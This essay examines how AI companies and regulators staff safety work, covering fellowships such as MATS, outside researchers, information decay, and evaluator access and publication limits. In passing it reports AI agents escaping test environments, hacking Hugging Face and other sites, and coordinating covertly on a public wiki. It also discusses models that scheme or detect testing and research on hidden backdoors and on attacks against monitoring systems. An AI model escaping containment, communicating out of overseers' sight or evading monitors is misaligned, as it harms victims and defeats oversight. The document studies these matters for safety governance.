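The main objection to relying on domain specialists is correct. Expertise in a known hazard does not teach someone how to align a model. The nuclear classifier can detect a worrying conversation, but it does not change how the model would behave when unmonitored. When AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations in July 2026, a security specialist could have explained how they got in and how much damage they could do. Alignment researchers are the ones who would need to explain why the agents carried on against real targets, and train the next model not to.

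OpenAI and Anthropic hire chemists and biologists to judge chemical and biological risks, and their job adverts suggest that neither company expects these specialists to solve alignment. Alignment researchers, in turn, may not be able to tell a dangerous laboratory protocol from a harmless one. Hazard specialists' lack of alignment expertise is therefore a good reason not to count them as alignment staff, but it is a poor argument against hiring them.

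More troublingly, a company might hire specialists and then ignore them because it does not understand their methods. This happened at the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes the NRC's attempts to use psychologists and other social scientists after Three Mile Island, drawing on work by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock. Valerie Barnes, a research psychologist at the NRC, recalled that engineers mistook her for a therapist and dismissed her methods as "fluffy".

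The NRC wanted numbers for its models of accident risk. Behavioural scientists at Brookhaven Laboratory identified more than 20 features of an organisation that might affect safety, such as how its managers made decisions, and proposed ways to measure them. But the assessments were expensive, plant operators resisted them as intrusive, and the researchers struggled to show that the features correlated with safety records. The NRC gave up and went back to measures it could count. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident, and investigators found that executives, managers, operators and inspectors had all behaved in ways that made it more likely.

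The engineers were right that a regulator has little reason to trust a measure it cannot connect to safety, but they treated a risk that was hard to measure as one they could ignore. AI companies may be tempted to do the same with mental health. A biologist's judgement can often become test questions with right and wrong answers, which engineers know how to use. A psychiatrist's worry about what months of conversation do to a lonely person is much harder to turn into a score, so it may count for less when the company decides whether a model is ready.

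### Who can hold back a release

Even a well-respected specialist may have no power to stop a release. OpenAI's biosafety specialist makes recommendations and briefs leaders. The company says its research lead on chemical and biological risk can "make decisive calls on technical trade-offs", but the power to choose between two safeguards does not necessarily include the power to decide whether to release the model.

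Companies sometimes act on specialists' findings. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because evidence about a specific hazard outweighed the commercial case for releasing it. This decision does not establish that the specialists could have prevented a release if the company's leaders had disagreed with them.

Experts at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) faced the same difficulty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where their expertise mattered a great deal, but only because a regulator could act on it. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections and meetings, but the plant shut only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives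 lost their jobs.

INPO now has other ways to make companies listen. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives of all the member utilities and tells them each plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. The head of a company whose plant received a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums to companies with good grades, and a company that left INPO would probably lose its insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but stresses that the NRC's power to revoke licences is still important when pressure from other companies fails.

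Critics doubt that an inspector can be impartial when the industry pays for the inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry funds, did not examine some plants sceptically enough. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so outsiders cannot easily check them. A specialist employed by a single AI company is even less independent, because the company both pays the specialist and controls the release of the model. INPO tells the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it finds serious problems at a plant, whereas OpenAI's advert for a biosafety specialist mentions briefing the company's leaders but no duty to warn anyone outside it.

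## Training newcomers and recruiting researchers from other disciplines

A biologist can tell an AI company that a model's answer is dangerous, but the company also needs people who can train the next model not to give it. Funders and training bodies are trying to increase the number of people who can do this work. Fellowships and courses train people who are mostly early in their careers, while research grants pay established scholars in fields such as cryptography and economics to work on alignment problems.

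### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety workforce was about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. For the newer figure, the author used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety.

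The count could be too low or too high. One academic objected that it misses people at universities who do safety research without using the label. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did relevant work. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

The total seems too low, judging by figures from MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. By January 2026 it had supported more than 500 researchers, and about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security (MATS, 2026). That would be around 400 people from one programme, or more than a third of the total. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, but that column is mainly about staffing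 at AI companies.

Training programmes have grown faster than the number of jobs. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, about twice the whole workforce in the 2025 count. The technical side of the field had been growing by 21% a year, which would add about 130 posts at its 2025 size. Some people attend more than one programme, and others find work at places the count misses, but the field would still have to grow far faster to employ most of these graduates.

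### Twelve weeks with a mentor

MATS pairs each fellow with one or more experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. In the stream run by Anthropic staff, for example, mentors pitch projects in the first week, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. In the second week, each fellow joins a project, usually under the person who pitched it. Fellows meet their mentor and collaborators weekly, and some teams also hold short daily meetings without the mentor. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium in the last week, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

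MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small group that does theoretical research, two or three hours is not uncommon. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy but will not debug code. MATS also employs research managers, who meet with most fellows weekly and help with stalled projects.

Fellows who meet a mentor for an hour a week get only 12 hours of mentoring in 12 weeks. The nuclear-weapon designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful. Fellows also learn from one another, since they share an office, meals and housing, and about three-quarters stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. But those who leave after the first 12 weeks have had little time to learn a field with so much tacit knowledge.

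MATS offers each fellow in its 12-week programme a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, or $43,200 in total. For a cohort of 120, that would come to about $5.2 million. The mentors are volunteers, but housing, food, travel and the salaries of MATS's staff would add to the cost.

About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers. A language model screened and scored the applications, and mentors then ranked those who applied to work with them. MATS (2026) compared application data from earlier cohorts with mentors' ratings of the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts.

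These figures cover only people who got in, so they understate how well the process separates strong applicants from clearly unsuitable ones. But they suggest that selection remains a serious problem even when experts do it. Thomas-Walters cites similar evidence from a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

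Other programmes either rely less on personal mentors or serve a particular employer. ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research to about 30 people at a time, and BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. The Anthropic Fellows Program lets the company watch possible recruits do research before offering them a job, which should be more informative than an interview. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*, over 40% of fellows go on to full-time jobs, though a language model wrote that summary.

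Courses for civil servants, such as those of AI Safety Asia, train officials who may never evaluate a model but could help choose the people who do. The number of graduates who become AI researchers would therefore be a poor measure of such a course. These courses may particularly suit governments far from the main AI companies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how researchers from poorer countries leave for places with higher pay and better resources. An official with a career in one country's government has less reason to leave.

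### What a placement rate leaves out

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have entered these fields without MATS.

Suppose 100 people graduate from a programme and 80 of them work in the field, but 60 of those 80 would have entered it anyway. The programme has added 20 people to the field. If it spent $43,200 on each graduate, it spent $54,000 for each graduate working in the field and $216,000 for each person it added.

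Even 20 may be too high, because some of those graduates may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. If that was true of half of them, the programme added only 10 people to the workforce, at $432,000 each. Thomas-Walters points out that testing this would mean asking employers whom they would have hired instead, and that none of the fellowships has published an answer.

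Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. In the invented example, if the 60 people who would have entered anyway each started six months earlier, the field gained 30 person-years of work that the figure of 20 leaves out. Speed is a reasonable goal if powerful AI is only a few years away, but a placement rate does not measure it either.

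Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Anthropic's, and none had published results for a comparison group. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, claimed that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define such a role or say how many graduates the figure was based on. The best-funded programmes often published the fewest details, though MATS was among the more open.

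AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of these programs to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some who seem to have entered the field through it may have done so without it. They also disclose that both directors of the assessing firm had attended the camp.

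The other evidence comes mostly from asking participants. In a survey by MATS, 24% of the fellows from winter 2023–24 said they might otherwise have done alignment research alone, and 13% said they might have done it with another mentor. Fellows could give more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% might have done alignment research that winter without MATS. In a survey of earlier cohorts, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this determined are the most likely to have entered the field on their own.

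Some alumni credit MATS with far more. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has said it would not exist without MATS. A founder is well placed to judge this, and one new organisation could matter more than dozens of placements. But this is a single case that MATS chose to cite. Only 46% of the alumni MATS surveyed in 2024 replied, and those with disappointing careers had less reason to do so.

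In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV, connections and a reference can all help someone get a job without making them better at it. They have some value for employers, who have trouble picking good applicants out of hundreds, but they may also give MATS fellows an advantage over equally able people who did not get a place.

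### A study that programmes could run

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The method, called regression discontinuity, relies on there being little difference in ability between people just above and just below a cutoff. In its simplest form, the researcher fits the equation

y = a + b × s + t × d

to the data. Here y is 1 if the applicant works full time on AI safety eighteen months later and 0 if not, s is the application score, and d is 1 for those admitted and 0 for those rejected. The number t measures the jump at the cutoff, which is the effect of admission on borderline applicants.

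This would take little work, because the programmes already have the scores and many careers are visible on LinkedIn. The programmes would need to settle the privacy questions first. MATS leaves the final choice to mentors instead of using one cutoff, but it put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and those who never got a place would be a natural comparison group.

The main difficulty is having too few people to compare. Suppose 80% of 60 narrowly admitted applicants entered the field, and 60% of 60 narrowly rejected applicants did. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 16 percentage points. With 15 people in each group it would be about 32 points, so the same difference could easily be due to chance. Small programmes would have to pool their data.

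A commenter from ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that the method measures the wrong people. The commenter expects that the three best participants in a group of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined, but the study would never compare those three with anyone similar. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for founding an organisation, which may depend on who the founder happened to meet.

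Choosing by lottery among well-qualified applicants would avoid this problem. Kidd opposed a lottery because top mentors volunteer and want to work only with the strongest fellows, and because useful results would take 6 to 18 months. Neither reason prevents MATS from looking up what happened to applicants it has already rejected.

### Experienced people who struggle to get in

People with long careers in other fields often find it hard to enter AI safety. In recent interviews, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and policy called it the most complicated career change they had made. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some left well-paid jobs to try, and seven eventually could no longer justify continuing.

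Employers have reasons to be careful about whom they hire. One received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. But five interviewees involved in hiring described questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Such questions are easy to ask, but an employer learns little from them about whether a candidate can manage a budget.

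Safety experts can also have trouble judging candidates from other fields. Alignment researchers may be expert judges of alignment research but novices at hiring a head of operations. In interviews, three organisations admitted that they had difficulty assessing credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. The problem is probably smaller than the interviews suggest, because many of the candidates volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, and people who had entered the field easily had less reason to respond.

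Żurek's review suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can judge grant applications. A former government official might become an excellent manager within months, but could not mentor an alignment researcher without first learning alignment. Employers who require years of AI safety experience for all these posts will therefore miss people they could hire.

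In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advise applicants to Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, which wants people who take initiative, work well with others and share its mission. Some roles depend more on engineering than on research experience. Applicants may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and most who don't will probably fail. Allowing agents should help newcomers who never learned to write code quickly by hand but can direct an agent and spot its mistakes.

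Farquhar and Shah define a shared mission as the belief that artificial general intelligence might come soon, that it could threaten humanity and that the team has a responsibility to act. They ask people whose previous jobs do not show this belief to explain why they want to change field. A sincere outsider can do that in a paragraph, which is far easier than working out which events to attend. The requirement probably helps the team agree on priorities, but it also makes the team less likely to hire someone who would question those beliefs. Farquhar and Shah admit that the team's focus on future systems has made it late to useful work on present ones.

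### Paying researchers to take up alignment

The Alignment Project lets established researchers contribute without applying for a job at an AI company. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, that was more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of this work, had given to technical alignment and oversight the year before. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and access to private investors for researchers with commercial ideas. The project's advisers include Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

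In February 2026 the project made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also supported it. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives £27 million as the amount available through the fund, but the UK AI Security Institute says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round. If the institute is right, the average grant was about £450,000, enough to pay a small research group for a few years.

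The projects cover economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are to solve), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund has two goals, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is to find out how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and the second is to find out how to design systems that do not try. Cryptographers and game theorists can clearly help with the first goal, since they already study opponents who cheat.

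OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the £27 million, and the institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the institute chose. The grants go to outside researchers rather than the institute's testers, which reduces the conflict of interest, but the institute still has a reason to keep a large donor happy.

The grants are less than ten months old, so it is too early to judge the project by its research. The number of disciplines and countries represented shows that the fund can attract applicants, but that was not the main doubt about paying outsiders.

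### Whether acclaimed outsiders can do alignment research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, set out that doubt in "AGI Ruin" (2022). He argued that a funder cannot pay acclaimed people from other fields millions of dollars each and expect great alignment work. Such people earned their reputations in fields where researchers soon find out whether a result is good, and they may do much worse without that feedback. They would not know where the real difficulties were, and neither they nor the funder could tell good work from bad. He conceded that very able people who were interested and had done the reading had better chances than a random person, but he thought it more promising to offer large rewards for good work already done.

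In July 2023 OpenAI took nearly the opposite view when it announced a "Superalignment" team. It called the alignment of superintelligent AI fundamentally a machine learning problem and argued that excellent machine learning experts would be critical to solving it, even if they had never worked on alignment. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems.

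The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. The team's end is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether machine learning experts can learn to do alignment research.

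Its best-known experiment is more useful for settling the dispute. Collin Burns, whom the White House later removed from the American testing center, led a study of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The team trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. When the training method also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model. The researchers knew the right answers and could measure how far GPT-4 fell short, which gave them the quick feedback that Yudkowsky said was missing. Nobody will have the right answers for checking a model whose knowledge exceeds any human's, so the experiment only partly addresses his objection.

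Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have another kind of feedback, because they can check a proof. In 2022 Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no practical test of its behaviour will find. The result matters to anyone who evaluates AI, and it came from people known for their work in other fields. But a correct proof does not show that its author chose the right problem. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, spent two years working on safety at OpenAI from 2022, and the best-known product of that work was a way to watermark text written by AI. Watermarking could help expose students who cheat, but it does little to align a model's goals with its developers' intentions.

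MATS counts more than 215 publications in four years from people who entered through its fellowship, with over 17,000 citations. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that citations show what other researchers liked, and that those researchers may be no better at recognising good alignment work. Apollo Research is a stronger example of what former fellows have produced, because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and other people can repeat its tests. Here too, newcomers have done well where they could learn fairly soon whether they were wrong.

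Yudkowsky's case against hiring outsiders therefore seems too broad, but he identifies a real weakness in the evidence for hiring them. Outsiders' clearest successes concern present models or problems with precise mathematical definitions. Farquhar and Shah, who work on alignment at a leading company, also expect that much of the research on current systems will not apply to the ones that pose significant risks.

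The same lack of feedback weakens the case for relying on veterans, because their track records are poor evidence of their judgement about far more capable systems. This is a reason to fund several approaches, including some from people who do not share the field's assumptions. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its grant, saying that today's dominant methods might fail as AI advances.

Outsiders still need someone to explain which problems matter and which ideas have already failed. The Alignment Project offers some grant-holders expert guidance, which partly addresses Yudkowsky's objection. But most of the people who can give this guidance are experienced researchers whom fellowships also need as mentors, and Kidd says strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows.

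## What outsiders can learn when AI is fast and secret

Mentors can teach newcomers only what they know themselves, and much of what anyone knows about frontier models soon goes out of date. A few companies also keep the newest knowledge private. Even if every developer published everything, an official who read it all would have to relearn much of it within a year or so. Faster hiring helps with this problem but does almost nothing about secrecy, which would keep outsiders from seeing how the companies train their models even if AI stopped improving.

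### How quickly a picture of AI goes out of date

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores on another test rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. An adviser who left an AI company that spring, sure that models could not solve such puzzles, would have been wrong by winter.

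A simple formula illustrates what this means for hiring. Suppose that half of a specialist's knowledge of what models can do is out of date after 12 months. The share still good after t months is then

share left = 2^(−t/12)

A recruitment that takes nine months costs about 40% of the knowledge, and one that takes a week costs about 1%.

The 12-month figure is invented, and the formula simplifies in other ways too. The two tests suggest that 12 months may be too long for beliefs about what models cannot do, but they are among the tests where scores rose fastest, and tests where scores barely moved get little attention. Knowledge also doesn't fade smoothly. It can stay accurate for months and then become outdated the day a company releases a new model, so the curve is at best an average.

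A more serious problem is that candidates keep learning while they wait. A researcher who spends the nine months at a frontier company arrives with fresh knowledge, but until then the agency has to rely on its existing staff's older knowledge. The researcher's knowledge starts to age after joining, if the new job gives less access to the latest models. By the same formula, someone who could fully catch up every three months would never fall below 84%. So a regulator that hires in a week but gets access to new models once a year still has the larger part of the problem to solve.

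Some knowledge stays useful much longer, even as models change. Twelve successes in a row are the same statistical evidence whichever model achieved them. Good security practice, such as cutting a dangerous test off from the internet, also applies to new models, as does the habit of checking whether a score of zero comes from a broken tool. Test design probably becomes outdated faster than statistics. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would, which is a poor way to test an agent that works alone for hours.

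Suppose, then, that half of a specialist's knowledge has a half-life of six months and the other half a half-life of ten years:

share left = ½ × 2^(−t/6) + ½ × 2^(−t/120)

After nine months 65% is left, compared with 59% in the simpler model. After five years 35% is left, compared with only 3%. The simpler model is therefore accurate enough for judging a hiring delay, but it greatly underestimates how much is left over a career. It makes sense for an agency to hire people for the knowledge that goes out of date slowly, and to rely on access to models to keep the rest current.

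### What companies keep to themselves

The main things AI companies keep secret are their unreleased models, how they train their models, how their own staff use them, and what has gone wrong. They have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers. But secrecy also protects them from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

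The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, lists the information gap between developers and everyone else among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. It also warns that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so even an outsider with access may see unusually good behaviour.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by Stanford University researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed some questions and added companies, so the fall overstates how much any one company's disclosure declined. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. Even a high score would not be enough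 for a regulator, because the index measures what companies publish, and some of what a regulator needs should not be public.

Secrecy also makes the problem of speed worse. The model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders who learned only from released models would not have known it existed. Laws have started to address this, though California's still relies on developers to write their own summaries of the risks. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

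### Who told the regulators about the escapes

The incidents of 2026 show how information about a failure reaches, or fails to reach, a regulator. Hugging Face was the first to reveal the July attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The first public authority known to have heard of the attack therefore learned of it from the victim.

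OpenAI's security alerts flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). If OpenAI told the European Commission before the public, as officials said in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express), the Commission learned who was behind the attack on Hugging Face at most a day or so before everyone else.

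OpenAI therefore took little time to tell the Commission what had happened, but much longer to understand it. In late May, about eight weeks before the July alert, one of its internal teams had noticed agents communicating improperly and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an earlier security incident on 5 July did not grasp this. No reporting rule can make a company report what its managers have not worked out. The laser laboratories Collins studied had a similar problem.

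| Incident | When it happened | How the public authority learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Police from the victim, by 16 July; the Commission from OpenAI, by 21 July |
| Three companies hacked in Anthropic's tests | Disclosed 30 July | The Commission from Anthropic, before the disclosure |
| British institute's own exercise | 25–28 July | The institute's own monitoring, on 28 July |
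| German wiki | 11 May–2 July | No formal report, according to Euractiv; the Commission knew by 7 September |
| RubyGems, a software registry | May | No formal report; outside researchers revealed it on 11 September |

In Britain the information went the other way, from a public body to the developer. The AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers in its own hacking exercise on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) says the institute told it on 3 August that GPT-5.6 Sol was behind two of the 19 events. A public body that runs its own tests can know about a failure before the developer does. A private contractor, Irregular, had told OpenAI on 29 July about another incident, in which a model attacked a real website whose name happened to match a fictional target's.

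Independent researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases. Four of them found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Asked about the case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not give its date. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The two accounts are consistent if the spokesperson meant a report about Hugging Face.

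The RubyGems researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in the registry. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. By OpenAI's account, then, there was nothing serious to report. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves it unclear how serious an incident must be, so the company is the first to judge whether its own incident qualifies. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

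California's rule is more precise and perhaps narrower. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical incident, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that harmed only computers would have to qualify some other way, for example because the model had deceived its developer to get round safety controls. Most governments have less than this. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

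By 1 September, without waiting for further reports, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October because it considered the information they had volunteered insufficient, according to Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

### How far inside an evaluator can get

What an outsider can detect depends mostly on access.

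| Access | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How released models behave, and traces that agents leave on public sites | Unreleased models, training, internal use |
| A model before release | Dangerous abilities, and some of the model's reasoning | Why the model behaves as it does, and how it behaves when nobody is testing it |
| Documents and interviews | Weak arguments and thin evidence in a company's safety case | Whatever staff leave out or do not know |
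| Training records | Whether bad behaviour appeared or grew during training | How staff later use the model |
| Work inside the company | Practices and problems that nobody thought to report | Whatever remains off limits |

Public access is more useful than it seems. It was enough for researchers to expose the wiki, but only because the agents had left their messages on a public site.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and whether they might escape control, had much better access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This access helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or cheats. But METR warned that its main measurement depended heavily on how it chose to detect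 and treat some of the model's behavior.

For an earlier review of Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such access lets an outsider test a company's argument as well as its model. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks from AI that automates AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and framing made it weak evidence. A reviewer needs slow knowledge, of statistics and survey design, to spot this. But the reviewer still depends on the company's honesty, because a company determined to mislead could choose which documents to hand over.

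Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, because a model that schemes well enough will behave well in a test. Apollo wants outsiders to examine the training run too, including earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received, and what the developer did about warning signs. For example, outsiders might find that an earlier version cheated openly and that later ones stopped cheating only in situations that looked like tests. This seems right in principle, but an evaluator would have to find the relevant episodes among an enormous number of others, and outsiders have little practical experience with the method.

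Outsiders get the fullest access through what the European AI Office calls embedded evaluation. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* defined it as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The office already has legal powers of access but is still working out what to ask for. It invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027, asking, among other things, how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and get advance notice of new training methods, and who should settle disputes about scope.

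Anthropic was the first developer to give an outside evaluator, METR, employee-level access. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing only a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

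OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules.

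The limits on conversation are probably the most damaging. The point of working inside a company is to pick up what nobody writes down, but an evaluator who has to request each meeting must already know whom to ask for. Three safety researchers also called the arrangement a retreat. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, reportedly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give the researchers' former colleagues a reason to say little to evaluators.

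Outsiders can find flaws in a system within weeks if they can attack it directly. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. In October someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. Learning how a company makes decisions, and noticing when it departs from its rules, surely takes longer, so four months seems short for that.

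### What evaluators may publish, and who pays

An evaluator who learns something important may not be free to disclose it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR stated this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports.

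The terms later improved. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish. Apollo must let OpenAI redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

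The companies reasonably fear, as the weapons laboratories did, that outsiders could carry secrets to a rival. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. But the facts that would help a rival are often the ones that show whether a model is dangerous. One remedy under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but there are few such evaluators, and they would lose the chance to compare companies.

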